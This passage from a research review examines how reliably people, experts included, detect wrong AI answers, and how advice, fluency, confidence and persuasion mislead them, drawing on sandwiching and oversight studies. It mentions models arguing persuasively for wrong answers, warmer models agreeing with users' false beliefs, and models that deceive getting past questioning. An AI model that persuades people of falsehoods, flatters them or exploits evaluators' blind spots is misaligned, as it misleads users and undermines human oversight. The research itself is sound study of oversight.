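Unlike the medical ratings, *FindTheFlaws* compares experts' verdicts with a ground truth. The material covers medicine, law, programming and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the legal, surgical and Lojban arguments, and GPT-4 wrote the exam answers and the arguments about programs. People wrote the programs, and GPT-4 inserted the bugs. The table compares the experts' scores with those of the most accurate model that Recchia and colleagues tested. None of the models they tested is newer than early 2025.

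| Material | Judge | Wrong items approved | Judge's accuracy | Accept-everything baseline | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | One programmer | 2.2% | 98.4% | 49.9% | 97.2% |
| Arguments about those programs | One programmer | 8.4% | 92.2% | 33.5% | 89.7% |
| Sentences on surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 10.3% | 91.1% | 76.8% | 91.2% |
| Sentences on Lojban | One expert | 13.3% | 92.3% | 45.9% | 83.7% |
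| Sentences on law | One expert | 18.4% | 89.5% | 53.2% | 89.0% |
| Medical exam answers | One clinician | 55.6% | 57.7% | 27.9% | 84.2% |

The experts clearly beat every model only on Lojban. On the medical exam answers, the best models far outperformed the clinician, although a panel of clinicians might have done better.

All the judges were professionals or experts in the subject, yet the share of wrong items they approved ranged from 2% to 56%. This is partly because some subjects offer a decisive test. A programmer can run a program, and the instructions asked for an input on which each rejected program failed. Programmers had this test even though Recchia and colleagues had kept only buggy programs that GPT-4 wrongly passed as correct, so the bugs were not easy for a model to spot. A clinician reading an exam answer has no such test. Recchia and colleagues had also picked the medical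 questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong.

The scores on law, surgery and Lojban make checking look easier than it is. They exclude the ambiguous sentences, on which the original reviewers disagreed, and they measure accuracy on single sentences, while a user usually has to accept or reject a whole answer. The legal expert approved 18% of the flawed sentences and rejected about 4% of the sound ones. If the verdicts are independent, then in an argument with one flawed sentence and twelve sound ones, the expert has an 18% chance of missing the flaw and about a 35% chance of rejecting at least one sound sentence. An expert who is right about nearly 90% of sentences would therefore be right about a good deal fewer whole arguments.

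Recchia and colleagues also had a Claude model compare the flaws the judges named with those in the original reviews. The legal expert flagged 82% of the flawed sentences but named the same flaw as the original reviewers in only 59% of them. Where the expert named a different flaw, some of the objections may have been mistaken, or the sentence may have had a second flaw that the original reviewers overlooked. On the medical exam answers, the match rate was 34%.

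The medical questions are also a rough test of whether a warning helps. The clinicians who first reviewed GPT-4's answers spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could search online. Some of their opinions helped to set the ground truth. After 149 questions, Recchia and colleagues told them that GPT-4 got only 20% of this set right. One clinician, who reviewed the whole set, agreed with GPT-4 69% of the time before the warning and 58% afterwards. The doctors who shared the second set of reviews agreed with it about 54% of the time both before and after.

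If GPT-4 was right on a fifth of the questions throughout, the first clinician must have accepted at least 61% of its wrong answers before the warning and at least 47% after it. The answer key may be wrong in some of these cases. The drop may not be due to the warning alone, because the later questions were different. Still, even with half an hour, medical training and a plain statement that the model was usually wrong, this clinician accepted many answers that the key marks as wrong.

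### Do people become more sceptical as questions get harder?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trust a model less on questions where it is more likely to fail, as a sensible evaluator would. The study covered OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM models, all now well out of date. Paid online participants, mostly non-experts, marked each answer as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure.

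The tasks ranged from addition to graduate-level science, and a separate survey measured how hard people expected each question to be. Many of the models did poorly even on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions in any task, so accepting every answer from these models would have been a bad policy.

Participants reliably caught wrong answers only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. The answer to an anagram is easier to check than to find. People expected almost everyone to fail at unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg", but once someone proposes "acknowledgements", anyone can check that the letters match. By contrast, checking an answer to one of the geography questions takes about as much work as answering it. The question asks for the largest city less than 98 km from Altea, on the Spanish coast. The answer is Alicante, but only because the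 much larger Valencia is about 100 km away. Someone who reads "Valencia" has to measure the distance to reject it, and someone who reads "Alicante" has to rule out every larger city nearby.

Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* reports that participants typically mistook wrong answers for right ones 10% to 40% of the time. Participants could tell which questions were hard, and the models made more mistakes on them, but participants did not reject more answers as difficulty rose.

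This implies that they were getting worse at catching errors. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 easy questions, and an evaluator rejects 22 answers: 14 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. On 100 harder questions, the model is right only 60 times. If the evaluator's skill were unchanged, they would reject 34 answers, made up of 28 of the 40 wrong ones and 6 of the 60 right ones. If they still reject only 22, at least 18 of the 40 wrong answers are accepted, even if every rejected answer is wrong. The false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers accepted, has then risen from 30% to at least 45%. The same reasoning applies whenever errors increase and rejections don't, unless the evaluator also becomes much less likely to reject right answers.

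Models that act as judges behave differently from people. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), they rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, while their detection of wrong answers showed no clear trend. Often the judge had solved the problem itself, got it wrong, and then rejected the correct answer because it didn't match. The strict outsider did the same in the GPQA example. Zhou and colleagues' participants tended to make the opposite error of accepting wrong answers, which is worse for safety because those answers reach the user. Researchers who use a model in place of a human judge may therefore see different kinds of errors than people would make, as well as a different number of them.

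### Programmers and mathematicians with older models

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, watched 12 programmers, most of them students, judge answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For each question, the participants saw one answer from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and one from a person. They had twenty minutes in total and got through about five questions on average, or around four minutes per question. They could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

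The programmers missed 39% of the wrong answers. ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly, so a programmer who accepted every answer would have been right 37.5% of the time. Beating that baseline meant little, because a programmer who caught 61% of the errors but rejected every correct answer would still have scored about 38%.

The often-quoted 39% figure comes from only five wrong answers, and a different five could have produced a very different rate. The programmers rated ChatGPT's answers 56 times, and about 35 of those ratings should have concerned wrong answers. Even if every rating were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 55%. The published figure of 39.34% also can't be a simple share of the 56 ratings, because no fraction with a denominator of 56 or less rounds to it.

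Kabir and colleagues also defined a wrong answer strictly, as one containing any factual, conceptual, coding or terminological error. By that standard, 52% of the 517 ChatGPT answers in their main analysis were incorrect. A programmer who overlooked a misused term would have missed a wrong answer, as would one who accepted code that didn't work.

All 12 programmers tried out some code to check the answers. Ten said they read through the answer for gaps in its logic, seven looked up unfamiliar terms, and four compared the two answers. Kabir and colleagues observed that the errors the programmers missed tended to be hard to verify, for instance because checking meant running the code or reading long documentation. Running code helped them, as it helped the programmers in *FindTheFlaws*, but they had to decide in a few minutes which code was worth running.

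Mathematicians face a similar problem when a proof is plausible but wrong. For *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a platform called CheckMate. Volunteers, from undergraduates to professors, used it to work through university-level problems with InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4, at their own pace and without knowing which model they were using. Before starting a problem, they said how confident they were of solving it alone. They then rated the correctness of each reply on a scale that went up to "completely correct".

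Some volunteers who doubted they could solve a problem gave the top mark to wrong replies. One such reply relied on a matrix being equal to its own transpose, which is true only of symmetric matrices. William Hart, a mathematician on the research team, found the mistakes afterwards.

These examples don't give an error rate. Apart from Hart's comments on a few replies, the correctness scores are the volunteers' own, so nobody can compute a false positive rate or an accept-everything baseline from them. Collins and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest having outside experts review the conversations. They also found a correlation of 0.83 between ratings of correctness and helpfulness, but volunteers who couldn't follow the mathematics may have marked replies correct because they seemed helpful.

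### What expertise and time contribute

The gap between 34% and 65% on GPQA is good evidence that expertise helps people answer questions, but the evidence that it helps them check answers is weaker. Half of Kabir and colleagues' programmers blamed a lack of expertise for the errors they missed, yet the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors. The study had 12 people and eight questions, so they could easily have missed a large effect.

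CheckMate suggests that expertise can also lead people to miss mistakes. Two of its problems were misstated by accident. One claimed that the equation *n*<sup>*x*</sup> + *n*<sup>*y*</sup> = *n*<sup>*z*</sup> has only one family of solutions in whole numbers, all with *n* = 2, without excluding the trivial case *n* = 0. Experienced mathematicians tended to supply the missing condition from memory and work on the theorem they knew. GPT-4's answers either mentioned the extra solution or were explicitly limited to non-trivial ones. Experts checking a model's answers may likewise miss small errors in familiar material because they read what they expect to see.

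We can learn less from these experiments about the effect of time, because none of them gave different people different amounts of time to check the same answers, and comparisons between experiments are only suggestive. The programmers who spent a few minutes on each question missed about 39% of wrong answers. The clinician, who had until then spent around half an hour reviewing each of GPT-4's answers, accepted a larger share of wrong ones. The outsiders on GPQA also had half an hour and made little progress. Time seems to help mainly when people can use it for a decisive check, such as running a program or measuring a distance on a map.

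The experiments on how well people check answers used GPT-4 or older models, so their error rates may not carry over to current ones. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that obvious fabrications are easy to catch and that convincing false answers are the real problem. If newer models have mostly stopped making obvious errors, people may now approve a larger share of the wrong answers they see, even though they see fewer of them. For example, if the share of answers that are wrong fell from 50% to 7% while the share of wrong answers people approve (the false positive rate) doubled from 40% to 80%, wrong approvals would still fall from 20 in every 100 answers to fewer than 6. Users would be better off overall, but an evaluator employed to find the remaining errors would catch only one in five.

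## Experiments on confidence, fluency and persuasion

An evaluator who misses most wrong answers does less harm if they know which of their verdicts are unreliable. When an evaluator says "I don't know", the developer can send the answer to an expert or leave it out of the training data. If the evaluator confidently approves a wrong answer, nobody has a reason to check it again, and training rewards the model for it.

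Confidence also affects how much a verdict counts. Suppose a developer takes independent reviewers' stated confidence at face value and combines their verdicts by multiplying the odds. A reviewer who is 60% sure contributes odds of 1.5 to 1, so seven who agree contribute about 17 to 1, while one who is 95% sure contributes 19 to 1. If the seven are right and the more confident reviewer disagrees with them, the combined verdict is wrong.

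To tell a confident mistake from a reluctant guess, researchers have to let people decline to answer, or ask how sure they are.

### Advice that was almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any question. The six questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People rarely write such details down, so a model trained mostly on text tends to invent them. Step 3.5 Flash, which gave the advice, nearly always invented them.

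In the first experiment, some participants could ask the model each question and the rest had no AI. "I don't know" made up 36% of responses without AI and 6% with it. The tool had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used replies recorded during the first. "I don't know" then made up 44% of responses without AI and 3% with it. Blank responses counted as "I don't know", but a tentative guess such as "green?" counted as an answer, so some doubt may have gone unrecorded.

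The third experiment also asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI averaged 30 and got 28% of the questions right, so if the scale is a probability, they were well calibrated. Those with AI averaged 76 and got 10% right. Differences in how many people declined to answer explain little of this gap in confidence. More people declined without AI, and they presumably reported low confidence, but even if they had all reported zero, the others without AI would have averaged only about 36.

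The last three experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining. In the third experiment, payment hardly changed how often people with AI declined. Participants might have forgotten the terms, and rating their confidence might have encouraged them to guess. The fourth experiment therefore dropped the ratings and repeated the terms beside every question. It produced these results:

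| | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| AI, unpaid | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| No AI, paid | 40.7% | 26.9% | 32.4% |
| AI, paid | 7.8% | 16.0% | 76.2% |

Payment made people with AI more careful. They consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when unpaid, and answered more questions correctly. But they still declined far less often than people without AI. Under the payment rule, the average paid participant lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. Declining every question would have cost them nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments.

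In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question. Unpaid participants declined to answer 1% of the time with the advice and 35% of the time without it. Across the last three experiments combined, unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

Even 9.2% may overstate how much people thought for themselves. By the published answer key, two of the eighteen recorded replies contain an acceptable answer. One describes a cartoon turtle as green, and the other describes the football team's uniforms as white with dark blue trim. Someone who copied every reply would score between 6% and 11%, depending on how the coders treated the trim. Unpaid participants who automatically saw the advice scored 7%, about what copying alone would produce.

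The fall in "I don't know" responses could reflect sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't, because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know that, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has some reason to trust one here. The fall in correct answers is better evidence of a problem. Random assignment made the groups comparable, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

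The experiments show how susceptible people are to wrong advice, but not how often they are misled in ordinary use. The researchers chose the questions and the model so that the advice would be wrong. When they asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions, all three got the one about Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right on the others. If a model is wrong on 5% of the questions someone asks, that person can be misled on at most 5% of them, however trusting they are.

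### A chatbot that is right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested advice that was sometimes right. They used seven puzzles of a type designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. About two-thirds of the 359 participants in the first study could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation each time.

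Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71% of the puzzles where its answer was right and 31.5% of those where it was wrong.

The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have made the same mistake unaided. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. Participants consulted it on 53% of these puzzles. Assuming it had no effect on the rest, wrong advice made them miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved in roughly a quarter of consultations.

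Across right and wrong advice combined, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people working alone. Their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, a larger increase than in their accuracy. Confidence didn't fall significantly among those who happened to get more wrong replies.

Neither set of experiments was designed to show why people accept wrong advice. People may take fluent writing as a sign of knowledge, trust an assistant because it has been right before, or find its arguments convincing. Other experiments partly separate these causes, each of which needs a different remedy.

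### Fluency taken for knowledge

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 301 people read a question and a model's explanation, then estimated how likely the model's answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

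The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, so little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful reached them. People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the overestimate would probably be smaller on easier questions.

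A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Some responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Others added a short explanation of about 24 to 34 words, or a long one of about 64 to 115. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that length alone can raise trust.

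A friendly tone can also mislead. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a study in which researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The retrained models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Users' liking for agreeable answers can also affect how they rate them.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluency also explains their results. They use the term "epistemia", which Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* explains as mistaking linguistic plausibility for truth. Fluency may be the explanation, but their experiments never compared fluent advice with clumsy advice, so participants might have followed a badly written reply just as readily.

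One remedy is for the model to say when it is unsure. People trusted an answer much less when the explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". The researchers then reanalysed only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates of whether an answer was correct were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Because the reanalysis used existing responses, it doesn't show how people would react to a model that always matched its wording to its confidence.

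Matching the wording did not improve participants' own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning can make a non-expert doubt an answer without helping them find the right one. That may be enough for an evaluator who can pass the question to an expert, but it is less useful to someone who has to act on the answer.

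Expressing doubt also lowered trust in correct answers, because the experiment attached "I am not sure" to right and wrong answers alike. A model that withholds its doubtful answers also withholds some correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* calculates that a model would have to discard over half of its valid answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. Out of 100 answers, users would lose at least 38 of the 75 correct ones to avoid about 23 of the 25 errors.

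### Trust earned by earlier answers

People also judge an adviser by its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far students trusted an assistant with a good or bad record. Each student answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the assistant either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one, and the fifth was used to measure trust.

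The third experiment, with 420 students, was the strictest. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. Some had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line message stating its answer. The table gives the share of students whose final answer was wrong.

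| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. An earlier experiment without feedback ended with a question on which students were unsure. The assistant persuaded 90% of them if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong. The students evidently could not judge its reliability from the conversations well enough to act on it.

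Students given feedback became much harder to mislead if the assistant had been wrong before, but easier to mislead if it had been right. Two-thirds of those whose assistant had been right gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Someone who has checked a model's work for months and found it sound may be similarly unprepared for a serious mistake.

Trust can come from sources other than a good record. In the first experiment, on the first question, before the assistants had any record, the one that would be right every time persuaded 80% of the students who initially disagreed with it. In the fourth experiment, students relied more on AI advisers than on human ones, by 83% to 65%.

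The third experiment can't show whether feedback makes people too sceptical, because the last piece of advice was always wrong, so rejecting it was always correct. In the first experiment, the last piece of advice was right for about half of the students, all of whom had received feedback on the earlier questions. Their accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Feedback had changed how much they trusted each assistant, but this did not make them more accurate when the assistant's earlier record was a poor predictor of whether its next answer would be right.

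### Arguments built to persuade

The one-line messages also show how much the argument itself contributes. Across all groups in the third experiment, 42% of students chose the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line message that gave no reasons. Some of the difference may come from having a conversation at all, since the assistant can also respond to objections and build rapport.

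Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared how persuasive AI models and people paid to persuade are. In their main study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz on trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who argued for the right answer on about half of the questions and the wrong one on the rest. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

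| Quiz takers' accuracy | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%. Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by 15 points, about twice as much as the human arguments did. Its arguments for right answers raised accuracy by 12 points, so with equal numbers of each, quiz takers scored about as well as they would have alone. In a follow-up with a somewhat different set of questions, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy from 75% to 84% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 58% when it argued for wrong ones.

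Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. It also used more absolute words, such as "completely" and "totally", and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them often. Liu and colleagues suggest that these confident claims explain part of Claude's advantage. But they did not vary the wording experimentally, and Claude's messages differed from the human ones in many other ways. Fluency may also persuade people, and its effect is hard to fully separate from that of confidence.

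Quiz takers became more resistant to Claude's arguments for wrong answers as the quiz went on, with compliance falling by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. When Claude argued for the right answer, compliance fell by less than half a point per question, which could be due to chance.

Spotting a bad argument seems to make people more cautious afterwards. Liu and colleagues looked at quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Overall compliance with Claude fell from 73% to 60% after such an experience, but a similar experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. The analysis was exploratory and doesn't separate later good advice from later bad advice, so some of the extra caution may have been misplaced.

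This protects only people who know enough to recognise a bad argument. Jones and colleagues found a similar limit. In the first conversation, about a question that students had answered confidently, the assistant persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right, compared with 57% when it was wrong. On later questions where students were unsure, true arguments had no such advantage. People evaluating a model that knows more than they do will often be similarly unsure.

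### Payment combined with feedback

The best result against wrong advice came from Shaw and Nave's third study, which had 450 participants. Some of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, payment and feedback raised the share of wrong advice rejected from 20% to 42%. The participants who received payment and feedback also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92% of the time instead of 88%, so there was no sign that they relied on the chatbot too little.

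Wrong advice still lowered accuracy substantially. Participants who received payment and feedback solved 64% of puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% when the chatbot gave a wrong answer. This 19-point gap was, if anything, larger than the 12-point gap among participants who received neither. Payment and feedback seem to have improved people's reasoning generally without making them less vulnerable to the chatbot's wrong answers.

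The study can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. The film experiments suggest that payment alone helps somewhat. Feedback requires a known answer, which evaluators lack on questions beyond their expertise. A developer could give evaluators feedback on a sample of questions that experts can answer, but if the model did well on that sample, evaluators might trust it more on the remaining questions, including those it got wrong.

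## Experiments that give evaluators research time or an AI assistant

Researchers can give evaluators time to look things up, a model to question, or a second model that points out possible mistakes. Unlike feedback, these kinds of help don't require anyone to know the answer in advance. Researchers can compare the results with how well people do alone and how well they would do by accepting everything the model says.

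### Chatting with an unreliable model

The first sandwiching experiment was encouraging. Bowman and colleagues hired ten people to answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Five worked on MMLU, a set of school, university and professional exam questions. The other five worked on QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. These five had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, but the model had the full text. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it or any other source.

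| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who could consult the model scored about ten points above the model's best score on both tests. On MMLU, they reported asking it for individual facts before mentioning the test question, or asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question and clearing the conversation in between. On QuALITY, they reported asking for a quotation from the story and then looking for it in the text.

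The table leaves out one person from each group. Those two scored 84% and 89% alone, better than the average person did with the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. The exclusion left only four people per test and made it harder to see cases where the model didn't help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which a real supervisor couldn't do. That may not have mattered much, since their accuracy rose by less than one point between the first and second halves.

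However, their combined vote was overconfident on some questions. It reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the MMLU questions but was right on only 81% of those. A developer who relied on these verdicts would have accepted about 16 wrong answers.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues later analysed the transcripts and found that longer conversations went with worse answers on MMLU, the opposite of what we would expect if cross-examination had exposed the model's mistakes. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one, and they did best on questions where they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

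Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often followed a simple strategy: answer the question if you know the answer, and otherwise defer to the model. The transcripts can't prove this, because hard questions would also lead to both longer conversations and more errors. But some rough arithmetic shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain. By the estimate used earlier for GPQA, which allows for lucky guesses, people who score 57.2% know about 43% of the answers. Suppose they answer those themselves and copy the model on the other 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time. They would then score

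0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%,

almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues measured. This assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they don't know as on the rest. The model probably does somewhat worse on those, so careful questioning may have contributed part of the gain.

Someone who follows this strategy never assesses the model's reasoning, and approves every answer to questions they can't answer themselves. They improve on the model only when they know the answer and the model is wrong. If people know a share *k* of the answers and the model is right on a share *q*, independently, the improvement is *k*(1 − *q*). With *k* at 43%, that is 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57% of the time, 2 points for one that is right 95% of the time, and less than half a point at 99%. These figures overstate the improvement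 for a strong model, which can usually answer the questions a layperson can, so its remaining mistakes are mostly on questions the layperson can't answer.

On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no difference. The strategy is of little use there because participants don't already know the stories. Their notes suggest that the model helped instead by finding the relevant passage, which they could then read for themselves.

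### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues tested how people do without such knowledge by giving 192 people recruited online four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The instructions recommended the techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

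Participants scored about 55% alone and 71% after the conversation, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. They answered correctly 72 of the 192 times the model's direct answer was wrong. But their overall score implies that they answered incorrectly roughly 100 of the 576 times it was right, so they lost more correct answers by doubting the model than they gained.

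Skilful questioning produced only 40 of the 72 successes, correcting about a fifth of the model's mistakes. In those 40 conversations, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model happened to argue for the right answer this time. In the other 12, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or seems to have clicked the wrong option. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

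Half of the participants also read a short argument for each option before the conversation. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the preregistered tests found no overall benefit. An exploratory analysis found that they did significantly better on the questions the model had got wrong.

### Research after seeing the answer

In the main experiment, the 106 freelancers judging GPT-4's answers on law, surgery and Lojban had about 20 minutes to research each one on the web. They earned $17.50 per question, or $840 for the full set. Half of them also received research guidance, a list GPT-4 wrote of six things to look up about its own answer.

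One question was which of two Lojban sentences, differing in a single word, better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 explained that one of the words meant "cry" and the other "scream", and the top priority in the guidance was to look up both, which anyone with a Lojban dictionary can do quickly. But the guidance was often poorer. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

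Freelancers without the guidance scored 74% and those with it scored 73%. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. Individual scores varied so little that the guidance is unlikely to have helped by more than a point or two. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. It disappeared among later participants, who had clearer instructions and earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

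The freelancers stated their confidence in GPT-4's answer after reading it and again after their research. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, although it rose more when the answer was right. The bonuses for later participants did not prevent this.

It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident in an answer when a search turns up no problems. Suppose a model gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and research exposes 10 of the wrong ones without casting doubt on any right one. The other 90 answers include 75 right and 15 wrong, so a sensible evaluator's confidence in each should rise from 75% to 83%. Confidence in the 10 exposed answers falls to zero, so average confidence across all 25 wrong answers drops to 50%. People who weigh evidence correctly should therefore become less sure of wrong answers, on average, as they research them, but the freelancers became more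 sure. Some of them may have started out less confident than the model's record justified, which would explain part of the rise.

Their written reasons suggest another part of the explanation. One freelancer had found nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Finding no objection is good evidence that an answer is correct only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. A layperson who spends 20 minutes reading about surgery may well miss the fact that disproves the answer.

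Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Both probably affected the freelancers, since they knew that the model was usually right and then looked for information with its answer in mind.

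Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. This group was small and not randomly assigned, so the comparison is weak evidence. Still, scores in the main experiment clustered around the model's own, as one would expect if most people followed its answers.

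People who have already seen the model's answer also can't provide an independent check on it. If a person who is right 73% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time answer two-option questions separately and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on about 62% of the questions and be right on 89% of those. An expert could then look at the rest. The benefit is smaller when their mistakes are related, as real mistakes usually are, and it disappears if the person adopts the model's answer.

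Recchia and colleagues caution that their null result may not extend to other settings. They tested simple kinds of help on two-option questions with lay judges, and the guidance was of middling quality. Longer debates between models, or judges with some expertise, might produce better results.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Such harm was much rarer in a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where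 an AI tool made pathologists more accurate overall. The tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and adopting its mistake made the pathologist less accurate in only 12 of those 120. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why the harm was rarer in the trial, but the trial illustrates that deferring to a very accurate tool does little damage on average.

### Giving people only the doubtful cases

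In both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people with the model did slightly worse than the model alone. This is a common result. Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. This is a strict standard, because a team can do better than unaided people and still fall short of it. The combinations tended to do worse than this standard when making decisions and better when creating content. Combining the two usually made results worse if the AI was better alone and improved them if the people were. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

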